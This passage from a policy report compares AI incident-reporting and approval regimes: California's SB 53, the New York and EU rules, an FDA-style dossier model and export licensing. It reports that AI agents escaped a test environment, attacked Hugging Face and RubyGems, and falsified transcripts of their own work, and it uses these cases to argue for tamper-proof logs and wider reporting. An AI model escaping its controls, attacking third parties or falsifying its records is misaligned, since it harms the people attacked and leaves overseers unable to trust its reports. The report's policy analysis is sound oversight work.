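The Act also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident reporting rules, if its incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard complies with California's rules by meeting that standard, and breaks California law if it doesn't. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could punish companies for breaking reporting rules without receiving the reports made under them.

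### How internal-use assessments became confidential

In July 2025, the draft of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of models used only internally, "something no major developer currently does", as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. By September, the bill required companies only to send summaries of these assessments to Cal OES in confidence.

The Assembly committee listed this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some incident categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

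There is a reasonable case for keeping the assessments confidential. Competitors, and perhaps attackers, would learn from a published assessment of an unreleased model what the developer had and how well it was guarded, so companies would probably write as little as possible. The committee did not make this argument in its analysis. It presented the change as a concession, and the companies gave nothing in return, such as fuller reports or inspections. A legislature that makes reports confidential could ask for more information, since companies no longer have their main reason to keep the reports brief.

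### The first year of filings

Almost nothing is public about what developers have filed. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page linking to its reporting portal, explains what developers and the public can submit but gives no figures. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its schedule of official reports, lists the first annual report for 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has reported an incident or whether developers are submitting their internal-use summaries on time.

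The year's best-known incident, the Hugging Face hack in July, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, the state said, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The models involved had escaped their test environment while OpenAI was testing them internally. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* counts roughly 1,200 AI agents (copies of the models working on their own), 700 of which joined the attack. Some of the agents falsified the transcripts of their own work.

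Nobody was physically hurt, so most of the definition does not apply. The falsified transcripts look like the kind of deception the law covers, but OpenAI would also have had to conclude that they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI argues that no developer can make that judgement with confidence. It also points out that the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that public information does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack passed that threshold. The hack would have been more likely to qualify if lawmakers had kept the earlier draft's wider categories.

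California still had its ordinary legal powers. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena for details of OpenAI's model security, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. But a subpoena is useful only once officials know there is something to ask about, and in this case they could learn of the hack from the news.

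A separate dispute shows that breaches of a public duty are much easier to catch. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The group could compare OpenAI's public promises with what the company had published, whereas nobody outside Cal OES could check for a missing internal-use summary in the same way.

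### Proposals to repair the California law

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would closely fit the Hugging Face hack. It would not cover the theft of a model's weights by a foreign government, or a model that escaped its controls without attacking a third party.

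The Institute for Law & AI proposes a wider list. Developers would report any theft of unreleased weights, any escape from their controls and any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not harm followed. Developers can observe these events, so they would not have to estimate catastrophic risk before deciding whether to file. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however much computing power went into them. Cal OES could add categories by regulation, which would help with the problem of outdated forms that the FTC has met in merger review. It could also compel records and testimony, and send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same failure.

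Those investigative powers address a disagreement about what SB 53 does now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had argued a year earlier that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

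The advocacy group is closer to the text of the law on this point. Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives, but the statute does not let it demand a follow-up report or order a technical investigation. The events of 2026 also fit the group's prediction, since the public accusations against OpenAI came from OpenAI's own disclosure, a watchdog and the Attorney General.

The Carnegie study recommends that California build on the law by making sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, strengthening the organisations that can evaluate models, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. It also argues that early choices, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency, will shape the system for years. Some of the study's contributors now work on either side of the reporting channel: one writer at Cal OES, another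 at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI.

Eight days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended going much further, with wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. With that power, the state could act directly on an alarming report, which neither SB 53 nor the 2023 federal scheme allowed. Developers would also have more to lose by reporting candidly, so the state would need a good way to detect when they fail to report. The legislature has yet to act on the recommendations.

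### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature adopt her amendments, which became law in March 2026. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) found that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes that New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and did not copy California's whistleblower protections.

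New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it occurred, while California gives them 15 days after they discover it. A New York developer that takes a long time to decide what happened therefore also delays its reporting deadline. New York reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers and read their confidential records. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York Act takes effect in January 2027, so developers have not yet filed any reports under it.

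Illinois based its law on the other two and became the first state to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. California had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 a year earlier, but the state's November recommendations would introduce outside checks.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency, the approach the three states share, is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to keep the substantive rules light, but it does less to justify three reporting systems. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal standard but not another state's, so a developer could have to report the same incident to several offices on different deadlines.

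### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office can therefore hear about a model while it is still in training.

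The much fuller Model Report comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show compliance with the Act. Signatories, including OpenAI, promise to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market. They must describe the model and its intended behavior, document their risk evaluations and safeguards, explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and include any reports from outside evaluators. They may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

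A developer can send a short interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The developer must update the report if its reasons for releasing the model no longer hold, and at least every six months for its most capable models. The Model Report is submitted at about the same point as a merger filing, but its contents are more like those of a drug application. The developer does not have to wait for an answer, so officials may first read about a danger after the model's release.

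The Act separately requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the words of Article 55, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The Code turns this into deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.
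- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California requires only one short statement.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, so the European rules appear to have worked where California's did not, though the Institute for Law & AI doubts that they worked as well as this suggests. Lawmakers wrote the AI Act's definition of a serious incident before they added the rules on general-purpose models. The only harm it lists that could plausibly describe the hack is serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

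OpenAI's other conduct supports the Institute's caution. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this incident, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The company may have believed that the duty did not apply. Whatever the reason, the AI Office received a report on the incident that became famous but not on at least one lesser-known incident.

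### Secrecy and enforcement in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security, when handling the information they receive. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The American schemes have no comparable duty to delete. Deletion limits what a thief could take but makes it harder for officials to compare a developer's new claims with its old ones.

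Article 78(5) lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries under agreements that guarantee adequate secrecy. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that US officials could learn of incidents this way. This would be an odd route for a San Francisco company's report of an attack on another American company, but under present law it may be more reliable than California's own channel.

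Article 78 does not prevent the Commission from using a report to act against the company that filed it. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not give the company immunity. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents and information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

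These powers make the EU's reports more valuable than California's. An official in Brussels who doubts a Model Report can ask for the underlying test results and fine a company that misleads. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to ask for the assessment behind the summary it receives.

### Models that stay inside the company

The EU rules are weakest on models that a developer never releases, for which California at least has a channel. The AI Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI described the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack as "not intended for public release". The Institute for Law & AI argues that the duty to report arose more naturally from a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. Once that model brought the incident within the Act, a useful report had to cover the internal model too. An incident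 that involved only internal models might go unreported.

This gap becomes more serious as developers use their models to build the next ones. A model that writes training code or runs experiments can affect the safety of its successors before any outsider has used it, so a report filed at release may come too late to explain how the risk arose. The Institute for Law & AI proposes replacing California's internal-use summaries with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research. Developers would also have to tell Cal OES within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the last reported level. This would end developers' current freedom to report less by assessing internal use less thoroughly.

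In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models and would give the federal government a closer view of that work, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

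Such a duty would be more useful if it covered facts that officials could compare over time, such as the share of research tasks that models complete without human review, as well as the company's opinion of the risk. Competitors could learn a good deal from those facts about how the company does its research, so if Congress adopted the idea, it would probably have to add a secrecy clause like the one for merger filings.

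## Review of a full dossier: the drug approval model

Under the drug approval model, a developer would give the regulator everything it knew about an AI model, including the raw test data, and could not release the model until the regulator agreed. The state and European reporting duties do not require this wait. This approach follows that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine.

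The FDA's system began as something closer to merger review. Under a 1938 law, a company had to file safety evidence for a new drug and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, found the evidence thin. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time, and was still doing so in late 1961 when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Meanwhile, the company had supplied it to more than a thousand American doctors as an experiment, which needed no permission. In 1962, Congress ended the rule that let companies start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object in time. Since then, companies have needed FDA approval, based on evidence that the drug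 is safe and effective, and the agency has also controlled trials on people.

Both of Kelsey's difficulties could recur with AI. A deadline favours the company whenever officials can't decide in time, and a rule that covered only general release would miss early access for selected partners.

### The call for an "FDA for AI"

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models. He also asked for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, in testimony quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*. Two days later, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a federal regulator of internet platforms. Carpenter (2024) quotes an observer who called it "a kind of FDA for the automated content we consume". The AI Now collection also includes a proposal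 by Markus Anderljung and colleagues to require a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They pointed out that aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already require licences.

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Michael Posner of New York University had made a similar proposal.

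In October the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton argued for the drug approval approach on a podcast. He said a company can't sell a new drug until it convinces the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) adds that OpenAI had just shelved its newest model because tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and kept within its permissions. OpenAI made that decision itself, but under Hinton's rule a regulator would have seen the same tests. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), the approach came up at a closed briefing with US senators that Hinton had recently attended, though he cautioned that senators who attend such briefings are already more worried about AI than most of Congress.

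These proposals share the view that the developer should bear the burden when the evidence is unclear. A drug company in that position has to wait and run another trial, whereas companies planning a merger can go ahead. Putting the burden on a frontier AI developer makes sense because it can find out what its model does more easily than anyone else can.

The demand for raw data follows from the same view. A developer might truthfully report that its model failed in 95 per cent of attempts to write a working exploit. The full transcripts could show that most failures were one step short of success, or that the testers stopped each attempt after ten minutes. An official who saw only the summary would have no reason to ask about either possibility.

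### Human trials in secret

A drug company's first major filing is the investigational new drug application, or IND, which it needs before giving the drug to people. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, an IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a "clinical hold", so at this early stage the company doesn't need explicit approval. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, on a proposed trial or one already running, and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. It can do so because it has too little information to assess the risk, or because the brochure for the doctors running the trial is misleading. Once the company has answered all the FDA's objections and asked to resume, the agency has 30 days to reply, but the trial stays on hold until it does.

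All this can happen without the public knowing that the drug exists. Section 312.130 of the drug regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2025), forbids the FDA to disclose an IND unless its existence is already public. Such a rule would protect the secrecy of an unannounced AI model better than merger law, under which a notice of early termination can reveal a deal. As an exception, a person who received the drug can get a copy of any safety report about its use in them. An AI version could let a company read the report on damage that a test model did to its systems.

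During the trials, the company must report any serious and unexpected side effect that the drug may well have caused. It has 15 days from deciding that the event qualifies. If the side effect is fatal or life-threatening, the company has only seven days from first receiving the information. It must also report animal or laboratory results that suggest a significant risk to people, even if someone else did the work. California's SB 53 is much narrower, since most of its categories require actual injury or damage rather than evidence of risk.

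These reports also go to every doctor testing the drug under the company's INDs, because those doctors can protect their patients. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to warn everyone with early access to a model at the same time as they warn the regulator. The FDA can demand further data, which the company must supply within 15 days.

The company may deny that a report is an admission that its drug caused harm. This helps it in a lawsuit but does not restrict how the FDA uses the report, and the FDA can pause a trial based on it. Concealment carries a greater risk, because the FDA can move to terminate the IND if the company fails to report or leaves out material information. The duty to report continues after approval, again with a 15-day deadline for serious and unexpected side effects. The company must also file periodic safety reports, quarterly for three years and then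 annually.

### The dossier and its timetable of secrecy

To sell the drug, the company files a new drug application, which covers the chemistry, the manufacturing process, the animal studies and the human trials. It includes tables of individual patient data and the complete case form for anyone who died during a study or left it because of a side effect. It also includes a summary, which should meet roughly the editorial standards of a refereed journal, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

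The completeness rule may be the most useful one for AI. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the FDA can refuse an application that omits, without explanation, a study the company sponsored or other relevant information the company received from any source. A drug company must therefore submit an unfavorable study or explain its absence. SB 53 has no such rule for its internal-use summaries.

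Two FDA regulations govern what the public may see. Section 20.61 protects trade secrets, as the D.C. Circuit narrowly defined them in 1983, and confidential commercial information. If the FDA doubts a company's claim to secrecy, it generally notifies the company and gives it five working days to object before releasing anything, so the company has time to file a reverse FOIA suit to block the release. Section 314.430 sets a timetable for disclosure.

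| Stage | What the public can get | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Nothing if the application is unannounced; otherwise, at most a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data | Everything else, including the existence of an unannounced application |
| On approval | A summary of the safety and effectiveness data, side-effect reports with names removed, most study protocols, and correspondence between company and FDA after removal of protected material | Full study data, manufacturing methods, formulas, production and sales figures |
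| Once the FDA could approve a generic copy, or the application has finally failed or the company has abandoned it | Full safety and effectiveness data on request, barring extraordinary circumstances | Manufacturing methods, formulas, production and sales figures, while they keep their commercial value |

The last stage depends on when data stop being worth protecting. As the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* explains, a new law made the full data disclosable as soon as the agency could allow a generic version onto the market, when rivals gain little from reading them. A frontier AI law could likewise make a model's full test results disclosable once competing models had matched it, while keeping the training recipe secret for as long as it remained valuable. The law would also need a category for test results that are dangerous to publish, because a transcript in which a model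 writes a working exploit could help someone hurt people until the flaw is fixed, which drug trial data seldom do.

The timetable works poorly for unsuccessful drugs, which can leave little public trace, although the FDA began publishing some rejection letters in 2025. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, notes in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026) that the agency has long been criticized for secrecy about its decisions. CSPI wants it to explain withdrawn applications too, and thinks this may require a change of statute. Yet a government can regulate a product and still disclose its refusals. For high-risk medical devices, the eCFR requires a detailed public summary of the safety evidence after a refusal as well as after an approval.

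The device rule looks like the better one to copy for AI, with hazardous details removed from what is published. If a regulator refused a model because the model could evade its safeguards, other developers might be a few months from building one with the same fault. It would be wise to settle the disclosure rule at the start. In 2001 the FDA proposed to publish some data on unapproved gene therapies and on transplants of animal tissue into people, but it withdrew the proposal fifteen years later, according to FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* (2016).

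### Secrets that the applicant never sees

Suppliers of drug ingredients and packaging may not want to share their manufacturing methods with the drug companies that buy from them, but the FDA still has to know those methods. A supplier can therefore send the details straight to the agency in a drug master file and authorise a customer, in writing, to rely on it. The customer's application then cites the relevant pages by number, though the customer has never read them. If the FDA finds a problem in the file, it tells the supplier what is wrong and tells the customer only that there is a deficiency. A supplier that changes its file has to notify every customer it has authorised to cite the changed part.

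Frontier developers depend on outsiders in much the same way. A developer may not know how a data vendor collected or filtered its material, or exactly how a cloud company guards the building that holds the model's weights. With a master file, the vendor could show the regulator its filtering method without revealing it to customers who might copy it. One file on a data centre's security could serve several developers. A chip maker could file one for a component, and a frontier developer could file one for a model that other companies build into their products, since those companies would need to answer for a model whose workings they can't see.

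This arrangement could also protect tests. An outside evaluator could submit its questions confidentially to the regulator, which could then judge the test's quality without letting developers train their models on the answers.

The FDA ordinarily reads a master file only when an application relies on it, and it neither approves nor rejects the file itself. That is reasonable when the file describes a bottle cap, but it is a weakness to correct before copying the arrangement for AI. If a cloud provider holds several companies' weights, a regulator would want to check the provider's file when it arrives and inspect the building from time to time. The regulator would also hold the secrets of many companies in one place.

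### Why companies produce the evidence

Drug approval requires companies to produce new evidence as well as submit what they already know. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI* defines approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. It suggests that the opacity of AI systems may be a similar problem.

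Drug companies disclose so much because they cannot sell a drug until it is approved, and each unanswered question delays the first sale. Approval is worth enough that a company will spend years and large sums on trials to get it. Fines work less well on rich technology companies, which, the institute argues, build them into their yearly budgets. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is a clear example of a fine such companies could budget for.

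A large prize also gives the applicant a motive to overstate its product's merits. A company writes a drug dossier to persuade, unlike the internal studies it attaches to a merger filing. The FDA therefore reanalyses the data. Its statisticians can work from the patient-level records, so a company that left dropouts out of its averages has to expect the agency to put them back. The agency also inspects trial sites, though companies have sometimes got falsified applications past it. An AI regulator that copied the burden of proof but lacked the staff and computing power to rerun the tests would mostly receive polished arguments for release.

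### Tests that everyone accepts

Drug reviewers and drug companies can disagree about a result while agreeing on how to obtain it. FDA regulations describe an "adequate and well-controlled" study as having a comparison group, steps against bias such as random assignment and blinding, and a plan of analysis set out in the protocol. According to the regulations, scientists developed these features over years and recognise them as essential. A company can also ask the FDA beforehand whether a planned trial is likely to produce the data the company will need.

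No test of a frontier model has that standing. The Just Security article, which supports compulsory review, concedes that the comparison with drugs is imperfect. A drug is a fixed compound with a known formula, whereas a model's behaviour changes with extra training, what users type and the other systems it can reach. Carpenter and Ezell add that even defining the regulated product is hard, and that the possible harms are deeply uncertain.

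The FDA also approves a drug for a stated use and weighs its benefits against its risks for the patients concerned. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for approving frontier models, notes that the agency has cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Each has a defined medical purpose, so officials can assess how well it works, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, including ones its developer has not thought of.

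The raw data may also be less trustworthy than a drug trial's, as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face attack showed. Patients sometimes mislead trial doctors, but they don't keep the trial's records. A dossier of transcripts would need logs that the model could not alter.

The Just Security article makes an exception for cybersecurity, where a test has a relatively objective answer because the model either exploits a real flaw or doesn't. This is persuasive up to a point, but such tests are better at proving danger than safety. A successful break-in proves the model can do it, while a failed one may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. Since an approval system requires the applicant to prove safety, officials would have to set a minimum testing effort and raise it as methods improved. Deciding whether to approve the model would be harder still,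 because the skill that makes it dangerous also helps defenders.

### Staff, fees and the life of a product

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of review. The fee for a full application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, and fees cover well over half of the FDA's spending on human drugs. In return the agency works to deadlines, usually about ten months after it accepts a standard application for review. The money supports a large permanent staff of doctors, chemists and statisticians.

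A frontier regulator could also charge fees, which its applicants could easily afford. But its budget would then depend on a handful of companies, and it would compete with them to hire the same few specialists. Carpenter asks whether approval regulators face a real risk of capture, meaning that they come to serve the companies they oversee. A levy fixed by statute, which companies paid regardless of the regulator's decisions, would remove some of the pressure.

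Time is a harder problem. A successful drug sells for years under patent, so its maker can tolerate ten months of review after a long series of trials. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a review on the FDA's schedule would often end after the successor was ready. The regulator could save time by reviewing only what had changed and letting the developer cite its earlier dossier for the rest. But it could not assume that a small change was harmless, because a little extra training can alter behaviour that the developer did not mean to change.

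Approval may also come too late in a model's development. A company needs an IND to test a drug in people, but not for earlier laboratory work. The Hugging Face attack began during an internal test, which roughly corresponds to that laboratory stage. An AI version would have to require the first approval before staff connected a powerful new model to the internet or used it in ordinary work.

Even *Certified Safe*, which argues for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation, doesn't propose starting immediately. It lists three recommendations as urgent and four more as necessary before regulators apply the approach to frontier models. That seems right. The parts that could work now are the early ones (the IND, the hold, the safety reports and the duty to account for missing studies), which don't need an agreed test of overall safety.

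### Delay, favouritism and the federal refusal

Opponents object to requiring approval at all. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued in May that the need for officials' approval has held back promising medicines and would hold back AI as well. Delay does harm people in AI as in medicine, because defenders wait for useful tools along with everyone else. Drug law reduces this harm through "expanded access", which lets some patients outside a trial take an unapproved drug under conditions. Anthropic did something similar privately when it gave early access to organisations that needed to find their own flaws, and a regulator could authorise such access during a full review.

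The Cato Institute (2026) worries instead that an FDA for AI would punish companies that are out of political favour. It considers the risk especially high for a product that people use to express themselves. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes the worry hard to dismiss. Confidential dossiers would increase the risk, because outsiders could not compare a refusal with the evidence behind it. Drug applicants have some protection. The FDA must give written reasons for a hold, and a company whose application it refuses can ask for a hearing and go to an appeals court. Because the secrecy mainly protects the applicant, a developer that suspected a refusal was political could also publish its own file, except for the hazardous parts.

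For now, the US federal government does not require approval before a new AI model is released. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up voluntary early access for the government. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners; an earlier draft allowed 90. The 30 days match the waiting period for an IND application, but the order creates no equivalent of the clinical hold.

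The clause does not bind Congress, and a later president could drop it. Even its practical meaning was in doubt by late July. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions. The Just Security article, whose author works for Posner, objects that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that does not want to take part. It also argues that the order has already created the hardest part of a compulsory system, a government test of whether a model's hacking abilities have crossed a dangerous threshold.

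Unlike a drug trial, that test uses a classified process. The National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold, and the government shares the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy stops developers from training a model to the test, but it also means they could not prepare their evidence as drug companies do, by asking the regulator in advance what they will have to show.

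## Permission on security grounds: the export licence model

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two new AI models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of such models. The department was using export control law, which requires companies to get permission before sending abroad certain goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Supporters of the export licence model want the government to treat dangerous AI capabilities the same way. Officials would learn in confidence what a model can do and who wants it, and could refuse permission.

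Their best argument is that a developer cannot vet its customers alone. Anthropic knows more about its models than any official does, but intelligence agencies know more about which foreign companies answer to a hostile government, and often cannot reveal how they know. In the spring, Anthropic gave a foreign telecommunications company access to Mythos. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the company had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Some news accounts named a South Korean firm, which has denied any such link. If the suspicion was correct, Anthropic had in good faith given a powerful hacking tool to the wrong people, and only the government could have known.

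Secrecy fits this view because attackers could learn what to try from a public notice that a model can break a certain kind of system. A licence can also be more selective than a drug approval because it names the recipient and the use. Officials could let a bank in London use a model to search its own software for flaws while refusing the same model to a front company. The government already has the statute, the staff and decades of practice.

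The approach is much weaker against dangers at home, because export law mainly governs transfers to foreign countries and foreign people. It largely doesn't cover an American criminal with a subscription, or a developer's American staff using a dangerous model inside the company.

### What an application discloses, and to whom

A licence application describes a transaction more than a product. The exporter files it with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the quarterly AI reports in 2024. The application names the buyer, any intermediaries and the final user, and gives the item's technical classification, quantity, value and intended use. To export technology, the exporter adds a letter explaining what the technology is and where the recipient will use it. If the recipient is a foreign employee in the United States, the exporter also describes that person's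 background and job.

Under an executive order from 1995, the bureau has nine days to deal with an application itself or refer it to other departments, usually Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If departments disagree, a committee takes up the case, and the losing side can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. The process should take at most 90 days, not counting time the applicant spends answering questions.

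In fiscal year 2023 the bureau handled 37,943 applications, taking an average of 38 days each, and refused about 2 per cent. In the summer of 2025, thousands of applications sat unanswered during turmoil at the bureau. Delay favours the government, because an exporter that hears nothing still has no licence, whereas merging companies may proceed once their waiting period runs out. Before refusing a licence, the bureau notifies the applicant of its intention and allows 20 days for a reply. It has to give specific reasons only as far as national security and foreign policy permit.

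Encryption products have a quicker procedure that may suit AI better. A company can sell many of the more sensitive ones to commercial customers abroad 30 days after it submits a technical description of the product, including details such as its algorithms and how it handles keys. The National Security Agency also receives the description. The company doesn't need explicit approval, but officials learn how the product works before it spreads. For some products, the company must later report who received them.

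### The secrecy clause and its exception

Section 4820(h) of title 50 of the U.S. Code protects the confidentiality of export licence applications, licences, the department's decisions and anything officials obtain in an investigation. Like the merger clause, it is an Exemption 3 statute. If a developer submitted with its licence application an account of how its safeguards failed, that account would therefore have the same protection as a training method.

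The Secretary of Commerce may still release the information after deciding that this is in the national interest, a phrase the clause doesn't define. The merger statute gives officials no such choice. An exporter would also struggle to stop the release in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the export statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, on which reverse FOIA suits depend. The exporter could probably still bring a constitutional claim.

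The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can demand the files, and the full committee can publish confidential material if it finds that withholding it would be against the national interest. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, two Chinese companies on the department's trade blacklist. In about six months, the department had approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth almost $42 billion for SMIC's. Until the committee released these figures, the secrecy that protects exporters also kept outsiders from seeing how often the department approved licences, and so from judging whether it was too lenient.

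The clause does not restrict how officials use the information they receive. They may use an application as evidence against the company that filed it, and departments that enforce export law must share relevant information with one another.

### A licence duty for one company

The US Commerce Department can require an export licence without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes "is informed" letters, in which the department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The department has used them fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The letters are often a first step towards a public rule.

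Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips. The public found out within a week because Nvidia had to tell its investors. A general rule followed in October. A private developer would have no similar duty to investors in public markets, though it could choose to announce the letter, as Anthropic did.

Export law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" rule was designed for engineers who might return home with designs they remembered. It fits chatbots less well, because users read the model's answers but never receive its weights or code. The bureau said in 2009 that selling remote computing power was not in itself an export.

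In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a narrower rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation.

### Confessing to a violation

Exporters break rules in ways nobody else would notice, such as shipping a part under the wrong classification. The bureau therefore encourages voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a smaller penalty. The company notifies the bureau soon after it discovers the problem. For a serious violation, it then has 180 days to explain what happened, who took part, and what the goods were worth, and it must certify that the account is true. It gets no credit if the government had already learned of the violation from another source and started an inquiry.

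The bureau's guidelines set a starting point for the civil penalty, which officials then adjust for factors such as the company's cooperation and the quality of its compliance programme.

| Type of case | Company disclosed it | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to half the value of the transaction | Up to the full value of the transaction |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

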